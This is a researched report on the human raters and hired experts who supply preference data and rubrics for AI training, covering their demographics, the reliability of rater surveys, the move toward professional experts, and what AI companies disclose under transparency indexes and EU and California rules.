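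How Mushro recruited people also affected the result. Almost everyone who came through Mechanical Turk and the survey company Qualtrics was a man. Others came through WhatsApp and Signal groups by snowball sampling, in which each person passes the survey on to people they know, so most of the women must have come from these groups. One well-connected woman who shared the link with friends could have changed the result, and a different set of groups might have produced a majority of men.

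Respondents worked for Outlier, Remotasks, Appen and Telus, among others, so some may have judged chatbot answers. Mushro argues that women are drawn to annotation because it can fit around unpaid care, and that platforms reserve better-paid tasks for people with credentials or company ties, leaving most women with lower-paid tasks. AlgorithmWatch's interviews support the point about care, but the survey is too small to establish how tasks are divided between men and women. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a data vendor that has a commercial interest in the field but no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of women.

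### How the pools compare with a country's adults

The surveys disagree on almost everything except schooling, and even there the definitions vary.

| Pool | Replies | Women | Under 35 | College degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | 19 | 44% | 74% | 89% |
| Anthropic's select workers, 2022 | 28 | 46% | 46% | 71% |
| Anthropic's general workers, 2022 | 115 | 52% | 25% | 64% |
| Outlier annotators in the US, 2025 | 914 | 58% | 31% | 84% |
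| Toloka workers in Latin America and the Caribbean | 100 | 50% | About 68% | At least 31% |

Only the American raters can be compared with their country's population. InstructGPT's contractors came from at least ten countries, and four Filipinos are too few to compare with the adults of the Philippines.

American raters were about twice as likely to have a degree as Americans in general. Ganguli and colleagues reported that 66% of their red-teamers had a degree, compared with 32.9% in US Census data. In 2025 Oxford Economics found that 84% of its Outlier sample had one, compared with 42% of American workers. The 42% figure covers workers aged 25 and over, while 6% of the Outlier sample was younger and had less time to finish a degree, so the gap may be slightly larger than it looks.

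Only 2% of the Outlier sample and 2 of Anthropic's 143 respondents were 65 or over, compared with about a fifth of American adults. The Outlier sample was closer in age to the American workforce, with 65% under 45 compared with 57% of workers. One would expect this of a paid job, but chatbot users also include retired people.

Comparisons by ethnicity are less reliable because rater surveys and the Census use different questions. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that White people were only slightly overrepresented, at 79% compared with 75.8% in the Census, but their table lists 94 of 115 people as White, or 82%. The table also puts each person under a single heading, so a Hispanic worker who ticked "White" would not appear as Hispanic. The Census Bureau asks about Hispanic origin and race separately, and its figure for White people includes many Hispanic Americans. Comparing only non-Hispanic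 White people in both groups would probably show that they were more overrepresented among raters.

Hispanic people are more clearly underrepresented. They make up roughly a fifth of Americans but 9% of the Outlier sample, where people could choose more than one group. The gap may exist partly because the work requires polished English, but nobody has tested this.

### Why even these figures are shaky

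Raters often skip questions about themselves. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) describes a project that paid people for other kinds of text work and gave them an optional form on gender, ethnicity and age. Workers who skipped the gender question did 46.1% of the annotations. Skipping it didn't affect their pay. By contrast, 86% of the volunteers who talked to Google's LaMDA returned the company's survey.

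Some researchers don't ask raters about their demographics. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) instead cites a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, which found that 75% of workers were in the US and 16% in India, and that women were 55% of the American workers but 35% of the Indian ones. The share of women in any one project therefore depends on which country's workers take the task, so a platform average from seven years earlier can't establish it.

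People who do answer demographic questions may not tell the truth. Huang, Fleisig and Klein asked Mechanical Turk workers which personal questions would lead them to answer untruthfully. Fifty-two percent named age, 41.5% gender and 32.2% education. Nearly 80% said they would give a false answer if they felt a question invaded their privacy, and some worried that requesters would hold their education against them.

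These results measure willingness to lie, so they don't mean that half the ages in a typical survey are false. The survey was also noisy. Huang and colleagues discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete, and had deliberately set lower entry requirements than most researchers do. Workers may also be more honest with a company they have known for months than with a stranger who posts a two-dollar task. Anthropic's select workers, for example, talked to its staff every day.

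Random false answers pull any two-way split toward half. Suppose 30% of a pool are women, and one person in five, of either sex, gives the wrong answer. The survey would record 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% women. The nearly even splits in several of these surveys could therefore hide a real imbalance. False answers about education probably overstate it, because vendors pay more for credentials, which gives workers a reason to claim ones they don't have.

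Borrowed accounts are another source of error. Oxford Economics invited people with US-based Outlier accounts to take an anonymous survey, so it couldn't tell whether the account's owner or someone borrowing the account had replied.

Raters come and go quickly. The Outlier survey took place months after Scale's large clients had begun to move their work elsewhere, so it describes the raters who remained on the platform. Some of those who worked on Google's or OpenAI's projects may already have left.

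### What the surveys leave out

Almost nobody asks raters about their religion or politics. OpenAI screened applicants on political speech, but its published survey has no question about their own politics. The other surveys described here don't report religion or party either. Ganguli and colleagues used US census categories, and the census doesn't ask about either. A rater's religion or politics could plausibly affect a choice between two answers about abortion more than a choice between two summaries of an email, though whether they do change the labels is a separate question.

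If many raters are willing to misstate their age because the question feels intrusive, more may misstate their religion or politics, so asking about these might not help much. A company could reduce the risk by explaining why it wants to know and by keeping the answers out of hiring decisions, but it can't use answers that are anonymous and stored separately to compare the labels of different groups.

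Among Anthropic's general workers, 92% reported no disability, while the union's survey of US data workers found that 34% had one. The union recruited through worker networks, where people who need to work from home may be more common. The wording may also have differed, since Anthropic listed specific difficulties with hearing, vision, thinking, walking and self-care. Of Anthropic's 115 general workers, 19 described themselves as gay, lesbian or bisexual.

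Class is the least documented trait. Williams and colleagues made the most serious attempt to measure it, borrowing questions from Latin American censuses about whether people owned their homes, how many rooms they had and what the walls were made of. Most respondents lived in concrete-brick houses, and all worked on their own computers and knew English, which the researchers took as signs of a middle-class background. But crowd work requires a device and an internet connection, so the recruitment method excluded the poorest people.

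In the United States, education is often the only indicator of raters' class, and it is a poor one. Most respondents to the Outlier survey were graduates, yet 87% used the income to cover rising or recurring living costs, and 31% used it for medical expenses. The survey had no questions about household income or parents' occupations, so its results don't distinguish comfortable professionals who enjoy a side job from graduates who can't pay their bills without it.

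## The move from general raters to hired experts

Most of InstructGPT's contractors had degrees, but OpenAI picked them for careful reading and agreement with its researchers, regardless of what they had studied. Since about 2025, AI companies have increasingly paid people for knowing a particular field, such as medicine, law or corporate finance. These experts still compare answers, but many now spend their time writing hard prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI model uses to grade other answers.

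### Why AI companies wanted experts

Raters can only improve a model where they can tell a good answer from a bad one. In 2022 almost anyone could spot an answer that ignored the question. As models got better, more of their remaining mistakes were ones most people can't recognize, such as a wrong drug dose or a badly drafted clause in a merger agreement.

AI models also became able to do much of the ordinary judging. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which AI judges agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. AI labels also cost far less, so companies have little reason to pay people for the same judgments.

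Labels from general raters also had a known weakness. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on comparisons tend to pick up superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting. 凤凰网 describes a related industry worry in 2025, that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much real work.

A computer can check whether code runs and whether the final answers to many mathematics problems are correct. Developers could therefore train models on these tasks without preference labels, by having a model try repeatedly and rewarding the attempts that passed. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But a program can't check whether a legal memo is good, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down what a good one must contain.

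These explanations come from researchers, vendors and reporters. AI companies rarely explain what they buy, so it is hard to say how much each reason mattered.

### How the change showed up in hiring

Mercor's growth is the clearest sign of the new demand. Its annualized revenue was $100 million in February 2025, according to Asplund in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*. It passed $2 billion in June 2026, four months after reaching $1 billion, Dagens PS reports. These figures overstate the growth in expert work, because some of the revenue came from clients who left Scale after Meta bought its stake, and Mercor also hires people for general work.

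Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its advertised payments would cover roughly 295,000 hours a week, or about ten hours per person, so the work is probably a side job for most of them.

Surge also promotes its experts, who include lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court, senior McKinsey project leaders and musicians with platinum records, according to 凤凰网. By 2026 it was also seeking investment bankers and doctors, at several times the usual rate for general work.

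xAI made the most abrupt switch. On Friday, September 12, 2025, it emailed at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people on its annotation team to tell them that their jobs were ending. Business Insider broke the story after seeing internal messages, and Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* summarizes its report. The email said "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). xAI itself announced publicly that it would "immediately" make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger, with hiring in science, finance, medicine and safety.

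It is unclear whether that expansion ever happened. In early 2026 xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians, but it had paused this hiring by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Stocktwits' *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, adds that applicants had overwhelmed xAI's human resources department. The backlog may have caused the pause, though xAI had also laid off more staff in March.

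OpenAI's use of former investment bankers is better documented, because Bloomberg saw documents from the project. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that more than 100 people took part in the project, code-named Mercury. They had worked at firms such as JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and KKR, and some were still studying for business degrees at Harvard or MIT. They had to pass an AI interview and tests on financial statements and financial modeling.

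The contractors were expected to build one financial model a week in Excel, for deals such as stock market listings and restructurings, and to write prompts in simple terms. A reviewer sent back corrections before the work went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told Bloomberg only that it works with experts in many fields, whom outside suppliers recruit and pay.

As far as the reporting shows, the bankers mainly supplied ideal answers, and nobody described them choosing between two answers. They also had to follow banking's formatting habits, down to putting percentages in italics, so OpenAI was paying for the profession's taste as well as its knowledge.

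### What the experts write

Workers described a long chain of tasks to 凤凰网. One person writes a question a user might ask, the ideal answer, and a rubric for what makes the answer ideal. Other people grade the rubric, or use it to score a chatbot's answers. Some experts write out every step that led them to the ideal answer, in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud.

Clients sometimes want rubrics only for problems that current models get wrong. The expert must then first write a "stumper", a prompt that the model answers incorrectly. This takes creativity because models fail at unexpected tasks. A model that can pass an advanced physics exam may tell a traveler to change trains between two lines that don't connect.

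Mercor also puts bankers, lawyers or teachers into teams that act out a working company. Each team gets email accounts and calendars and makes a hundred or more documents for its company, such as a fictional mining company considering a move into data centers. A second team then looks for tasks that an AI model fails at inside this fictional company, and writes rubrics for them. One team was called "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be many such teams.

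Mathematicians have a different routine. The student circe describes gave a model a question and its final answer, and the model tried to reason its way there. He marked the first wrong line and corrected it, and the model tried again from that point. It usually took three or four corrections to reach a sound argument.

Only some of the experts' work produces preference data. Ideal answers, like those InstructGPT's contractors wrote, give the model examples to copy, and questions meant to stump the model contain no preference. Correcting a line implies that the new line is better than the old one. Experts who write rubrics go further, because they record their preferences before the answers to be judged exist.

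### A rubric with points

Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at Scale AI, published a rubric for a medical question. GPT-4o wrote it from a reference answer, but physicians' rubrics take much the same form. The question concerns a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula multiplies his base deficit, a measure of the acidity, by his weight and by 0.3:

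40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq

The reference answer recommends starting with only about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), because correcting the acidity too fast can harm the patient.

The table applies the rubric to three invented answers. Answer A recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the need for caution but leaves out the arithmetic. Answer C shows the arithmetic and then recommends 150 mEq without giving a reason.

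| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts the dose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says the base deficit means severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
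| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risks | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 22** | | **7** | **14** | **16** |

The scores rank C above B and B above A, which gives three preference labels. A rater needs medical knowledge to put A last, because A looks thorough and its arithmetic is right. The order of B and C is closer to a matter of taste. Both get the dose right, and C wins because the formula and the arithmetic are worth eight points together, while the two criteria about caution are worth six. If the rubric's author had given seven points instead of four for explaining the partial dose, B would have won by 17 to 16.

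The exact points may matter less in practice than this suggests, and probably less than the choice of criteria. In training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with a fixed weight for each level of importance, and their best version let the AI judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score. Leaving out the importance labels didn't hurt either. A model trained without them scored 38.8% on a medical test, against 37.2% with them.

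### From one rule to many answers

During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against that question's rubric. Sixteen answers make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, so one rubric can replace up to 120 comparisons each time the question is used in training. The rubric's writer doesn't have to read any of the answers.

Researchers at the investment company Vanguard extended expert judgment even further. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite people's questions as better search queries. Experts graded about 100 of these rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as whether a rewrite kept the names and dates in the question. They then had an AI judge apply the criteria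 to eight rewrites of each of 79,000 training questions.

That is about 632,000 rewrites, more than 6,000 for each one an expert graded. The researchers describe expert judgment as "captured once and replayed at scale". They combined the judge's scores with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

Rubric scores also help because they can distinguish between bad answers. If a model succeeds one time in ten and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and a pass-or-fail test gives it nothing to learn from. A judge with a rubric can still reward the attempt that came closest.

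Grading this way is cheap. In a small demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), which used criteria from human experts, the AI judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. But a flawed criterion affects every answer to its question, whereas when one of 40 raters makes a mistake, the others' labels dilute it. Researchers at Meta report in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) that rubrics often miss important qualities, count the same quality twice or reward the wrong thing.

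The AI judge also has to interpret the expert's rule. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges and got substantially different test scores. Some of what the model learns therefore comes from the judge, and surveying the experts would not reveal this.

### The physicians behind HealthBench and other known experts

OpenAI has described in unusual detail the 262 physicians who helped it build HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots answer health questions. They came from 60 countries, and their 5,000 invented conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder. The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, for a total of 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or a penalty, TechRound reports. GPT-4.1 grades the chatbots' answers against the rubrics.

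OpenAI brought in these physicians to build HealthBench, an evaluation that measures models without changing them. HealthBench is therefore good evidence of whose medical judgment OpenAI uses to assess its models, but it doesn't show who supplies ChatGPT's training data.

Other developers can still train on a published test. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and their physician-written rubrics, and kept 1,000 others for testing. Their experiment is not evidence of OpenAI's own practice.

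Meta says it worked with more than 1,000 physicians "to curate training data" for Muse Spark, the model it released in April 2026. Curating could mean writing, choosing or checking examples, so the number of physicians who compared answers is unknown.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office and professional tasks, used the work of people in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in law and finance wrote more than 1,100 tasks and 19,000 criteria for *PRBench* (2025). Training projects may accept less experienced people than these evaluations did; Mercury's students, for example, had yet to finish their degrees.

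Labelbox, which sells the work of the people in its network, published figures on them in *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (2025) without giving its method. In the report, the United States leads in participation and the United Kingdom is also prominent, followed by Canada, India, the Philippines and Vietnam. The report puts the share with at least a bachelor's degree at 80%, but its breakdown of 47% with a bachelor's, 33% with a master's and 11% with a doctorate adds up to 91%, so the 80% seems to leave out the doctorates.

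The experts also come from fields outside medicine and law. 凤凰网 found vendors recruiting chefs, archivists, private detectives, wildlife conservation scientists and rental-counter clerks, so "expert" in this market often just means someone who has done the job.

### Whether general raters are disappearing

xAI's email suggests that general raters are on the way out, but the job listings don't bear this out. In late 2026 AITraining.jobs still listed low-paid work in English, Mercor was advertising for generalists, and Outlier wanted Tagalog and Swahili speakers.

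General projects continue too. In her second Mercor project, Katya scored chatbots' conversations with real users, many of whom were apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam, practicing their English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. This is close to what InstructGPT's contractors did in 2022, and it requires no professional credential.

The bargaining position of generalists looks weaker. When a manager announced new tasks, Katya's colleagues would drop everything and race one another until the tasks ran out. Mercor offered to take dismissed generalists back for less money, and according to circe the offer went to thousands of people. Mercor wouldn't have made that offer if it no longer needed them. Entry requirements have also risen, at least at Mercor, whose October listing for "generalists" required a good degree.

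Jemma White, chief operating officer of Prolific, told Asplund that AI companies had spent the previous 12 to 18 months focused on linguists, scientists and people with doctorates. White said this phase "won't last forever", because models are starting to know more than the experts who trained them. White expects companies to look next for people with cultural knowledge and particular personality traits, such as a calm temper, or resilience in raters who must look at disturbing material.

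Prolific sells access to people it has profiled in this way, so White has a commercial interest in the prediction. Some independent support comes from a 2026 advertisement for an expert in the humor of North American children in their early to middle teens, who could "explain" jokes in clear, logical language. Companies may still hire general raters, but for who they are, and some will be called experts.

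### Whose judgment counts

The case for experts is strong on matters of fact. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test, with clinical guidelines. The researchers used an AI model to sort the criteria and checked its results by hand. Of the 985 medical criteria, guidelines directly supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. General raters could hardly have written criteria like these from their own knowledge.

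The other 150 criteria concerned things such as formatting and when to ask the user for more information. A doctor's view of these is useful, but patients have to read the answers. Labelbox goes further in its report, where it wants experts to decide whether medical answers should put empathy or accuracy first, and whether legal advice should sound cautious or confident. These are partly questions of value, which a license to practice doesn't settle and on which Coyne would consult a cross-section of the community.

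Doctors do not all agree either. Borgohain and Mariathas studied 60,896 judgments in which 186 of HealthBench's physicians marked whether an answer met a criterion. At least one physician dissented in 22.5% of cases. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between.

Only 2.4% of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. Disagreement depended mainly on the particular case. Physicians were much more likely to disagree when the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, but no more likely when the medicine was unsettled. Clearer test cases might therefore remove some of the disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of it.

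The study also classified the criteria by their wording, and 70% were value judgments of some kind. That figure is uncertain because three AI models did the classifying and their estimates ranged from 71% to 91%. All the graders were physicians, so the study can't show whether patients would have disagreed in the same places.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, objects that the people who wrote HealthBench's criteria gave no clear reason for giving one criterion more points than another. It instead generates criteria automatically from published guidelines. That could work for facts, but guidelines contain little about tone.

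Rubrics have an advantage over older preference labels because they put the standard in writing. The values of InstructGPT's contractors are implicit in their rankings for 33,000 prompts, where nobody can read them. OpenAI published HealthBench's criteria, so anyone who disagrees with one can point to it. Most commercial rubrics are secret, however, and Mercor's contracts forbid workers to describe what they wrote. In those cases a small professional group sets a standard that outsiders can't see.

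### What happens when a model learns the skill

circe calls expert labeling "work that eats itself", because a model that has absorbed a skill no longer needs people to teach it. The best evidence is that the tasks keep getting harder. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge, told Fast Company about writing problems that no model should be able to solve for two years, only to watch ChatGPT answer one in half an hour, according to Dagens PS.

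Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but she also had to stump the model, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. For a retail expert who wrote prompts meant to stump models, the time allowed for each one fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She began secretly asking chatbots how to stump them, so the client was paying for human expertise that came partly from a machine.

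None of these accounts shows that a client ended a project because its model had learned the skill. Mercor canceled Katya's first project without giving a reason, and Outlier closed the mathematics student's account over a violation it wouldn't describe. To the workers, a budget cut or a change of vendor would have looked the same as a model's success. Some projects plausibly do end because they succeeded, but the companies haven't confirmed this.

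Forecasts of demand tend to reflect the forecaster's interests. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says that demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply, and that in ten years most jobs will consist largely of training AI agents. Arno Solin, a machine learning professor at Aalto University in Finland, told Yle the opposite and wouldn't recommend data labeling as a future career to anyone.

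In July 2025, Labelbox predicted that elite AI trainers would earn $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months, or by January 2027. By December 2026, the median advertised rate had reached $180 for both finance work at Surge and medical work at Handshake AI. The forecast therefore holds for the best-paying advertisements, though it may not hold for what trainers earn.

Experts may also lose the job of writing rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model with rubrics from different sources. On HealthBench, the model scored 34.8% with physicians' rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini had written from a reference answer, a gap too small to mean much. When o3-mini wrote rubrics without a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. The study tested only one small model in one field. If the result holds more widely, companies will still need experts' reference answers, but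 a model can write the rubrics from them.

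## What AI companies disclose about their raters

The best official figures on raters date from 2022, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google included small surveys of them in their research papers. Since then the companies have published increasingly long documents about their models, but they usually describe raters in only a sentence or a paragraph.

### System cards

Anthropic's system cards regularly include a passage on "crowd workers". The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores AI companies on openness, reprints the version for Claude 4, from 2025. In it, Anthropic says that it partners with "data work platforms", whose workers do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and keep their workplaces safe, "regardless of location". The card for Claude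 Opus 5, a 2026 model, still has a section on crowd workers.

In the passage, Anthropic itself says that people hired through outside platforms compare answers to improve Claude. It does not say which platforms it uses, how many people work on them, where they live, what they earn, how the platforms choose them, how old they are, or what schooling they have.

Anthropic's standard supplier agreement requires any firm that provides crowd work to meet the minimum expectations in the company's wellbeing standards and to "consider implementing" the best practices. A vendor that considers the best practices and rejects them has still met this requirement.

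Anthropic told the news agency AFP in October 2025 that it requires subcontractors to pay data labelers at least $16 an hour, the only recent pay figure it has given. That is a dollar above the median in the union's survey of US data workers and 50 cents below California's minimum wage at the time. It would be high pay in Manila or Nairobi if the rule applies there. The minimum is also a poor guide to typical pay, since two engineers who compared code for Claude Code reported $280 for about an hour's work. OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules for subcontractors on fair compensation, safety and workers' rights, but AFP reported no pay figure from the company.

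OpenAI devotes half a sentence to its raters in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two of its 2025 models. It says some of the training data came from "human trainers and researchers", according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Google lists "human preference" data among the training data in its card for Gemini 2.5.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outside researchers have tried asking the companies directly. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. Three of them concern data that people made or labeled for the model:

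- **Sources.** The company must name its top five sources of new human-made data by volume, such as an internal team or a particular vendor.
- **Instructions.** It must publish what it told each of those sources to do. If a vendor manages the workers, the instructions to the vendor count.
- **Workers.** It must give their pay, any country where at least 25% of them live, and the labor protections they have.

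The index's two-sentence sample answer to the question about workers describes an invented company that pays its own US team $20 an hour and uses a vendor in Kenya whose workers earn 15,000 shillings a month, or roughly $115. This answer would earn the point because the index measures openness, not how well a company treats workers.

A rater pool with the same mix of countries as OpenAI's InstructGPT survey would have had no countries to list under the 25% threshold, because the largest groups, Filipinos and Bangladeshis, were 22% each. None of the 100 indicators covers raters' age, sex, schooling or selection, so even a perfect score would leave most questions about who they are unanswered.

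These are the scores of five of the companies, with the models that Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists for them:

| Company and model | Sources | Instructions | Workers | What the company answered about workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Not applicable, because it acquired no new human-made data |
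| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It does not know its suppliers' labor practices |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Protections, but no pay or countries |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | General guidelines |
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "Not disclosed" |

IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, earned the point on workers without disclosing anything about any workers. IBM got all three points because it said it had acquired no "net new human-generated data", according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. IBM also said that it licenses data from Scale, so its model may have been trained on human labels from a ready-made dataset.

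Writer said it did not know what its annotators earned or where they lived, and the scoring rules give the point to a company that says it is unaware of its workers' conditions. Yet in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company describes the annotators' work in some detail. They ranked model outputs by helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with what the user wanted, and Writer used the rankings for direct preference optimization. They also received "detailed onboarding" and feedback on their early rounds, and those doing finance work had to know accounting.

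The rule has some merit, because an admission of ignorance is true and useful, and a company that had to guess might publish something worse. But the rule also rewards a company for never asking its vendor.

Writer also reported 20 million preference pairs, about 14 times the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. At Lambert's lower estimate of a dollar for each human label, judging each pair separately would have cost $20 million. The cost would be much lower if annotators ranked many answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so about 560,000 rankings would be enough. AI models may also have supplied some of the pairs, but Writer didn't say how many.

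Anthropic said that its human-made data comes from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors". It withheld the rest as proprietary, "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It had published rater instructions in its early research, but the scorers gave no credit for them because outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic still uses them.

Google withheld its sources, arguing in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that details about training data give attackers a "roadmap". On pay and location, it instead pointed to guidelines it had developed with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, under which a project should pay all workers above the local living wage. Google tried the policies on a few data collection projects and then rolled them out more widely, so they may well govern the pay of Gemini's raters, but it didn't say what any rater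 on Gemini 2.5 was paid.

The other eight companies' overall scores ranged from 66, for AI21 Labs, to 14, for xAI and Midjourney. The average for all 13 was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that drop comes from harder questions in the 2025 index. The companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to write their own reports, down from 74%. Anthropic was one of the companies that did so in 2024 but not in 2025.

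### The European Union's training summaries

The index is voluntary, but since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release a general-purpose AI model in Europe to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For models already on sale by August 2, 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

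The form covers every stage of training, including the one that uses raters. Section 2.6, for "other sources of data", gives as examples datasets "labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and human data from reinforcement learning. These examples describe preference labels almost exactly. But the company only has to tick a box and write a description in its own words. There is no field for the vendor, the number of raters, their countries, their pay or how they were chosen.

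The form comes closest to covering the raters themselves in section 1.3, where a company may describe "national/regional or demographic specificities of the training data". A developer could use this line to say, for example, that most of its preference labels came from Americans with degrees. The line applies only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. OpenAI filled it in with a general statement about the breadth of its data, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 omits it.

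The Commission could have asked for more. In September 2024, the month its consultation closed, *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content used to train general-purpose models* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) proposed a stricter form on behalf of Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, two nonprofits that campaign for an open internet. Companies would have had to describe how they had their data labeled and how they checked the labels. Those that used crowdsourcing would also have had to give "the recruiting criteria of the annotators" and their task. The proposal didn't cover pay or location, and a company could have argued that hiring a hundred former bankers through Mercor isn't crowdsourcing.

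The Commission says the final form requires specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law, and it was thinking mainly of copyright and data protection. A novelist, for example, can use a list of scraped websites to pursue a copyright claim. It is harder to name a right that depends on knowing who ranked a chatbot's answers, though the Commission also hoped the summaries would help researchers study the models' limitations.

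#### What the companies wrote

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September 2, describes human work in section 2.6. The company writes that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" for many tasks and gives one example, in which "we worked with experienced professionals" on data that represents real office work. This fits Bloomberg's account of the bankers who built financial models for OpenAI. OpenAI thus confirms that vendors and professionals contributed to GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't name the vendors or give the professionals' fields, countries or pay. It also doesn't mention comparisons between answers, so the summary is not evidence about its preference raters in particular.

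Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5*, dated July 23, 2026, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the types of text and images in its training data (section 1.3). But section 2.6, the section for human-labeled data, mentions only "acquired physical texts", meaning material Anthropic obtained on paper.

Anthropic's summary does not make clear where Claude's preference data came from. Anthropic may have counted labels from vendors among the private datasets it obtained from third parties, which it describes only as covering "diverse domains and content types". Some of the data may be feedback that users gave by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which has its own section. Some probably came from AI models, since Anthropic has long had models judge answers, and the form puts AI feedback under synthetic data. Anthropic is more specific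 in the system card, where it says that paid workers select preferences.

Meta answered "No" to the form's question about whether it had used any other sources of data for Muse Spark (Meta, 2026), although it says more than 1,000 physicians helped "curate" training data for the model. Both statements could be true, because companies must report each dataset under only one heading, and Meta may have put the physicians' work under another. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its image model, Muse Image, describes data that "external vendor networks and Meta personnel" had curated and enriched. If Meta counts the vendors' workers as improving a dataset rather than as one of its sources, they would barely appear on the form.

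Google has published a summary for Gemini 3 Pro. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a tracker run by researchers in Dublin, grades it C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. On the same two measures, GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+, and Claude Opus 5 gets C and D+. The grades cover whole documents and give heavy weight to scraped websites and copyright, so they don't measure openness about raters. The top grades go to small developers such as the French company Pleias.

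Some models may have no summary to grade. The lab had found 80 summaries but none for another 46 models that it thinks need one, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Summaries for these models could exist somewhere the researchers didn't look, although the law requires companies to make them easy to find. Coverage has improved since January 2026, when Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five summaries, none of them from a major developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

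### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover topics including the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, copyright, personal information and the use of synthetic data. For labeled datasets, the law defines "types of data points" as the types of labels. A company therefore has to disclose what kind of labels it used, but not who applied them.

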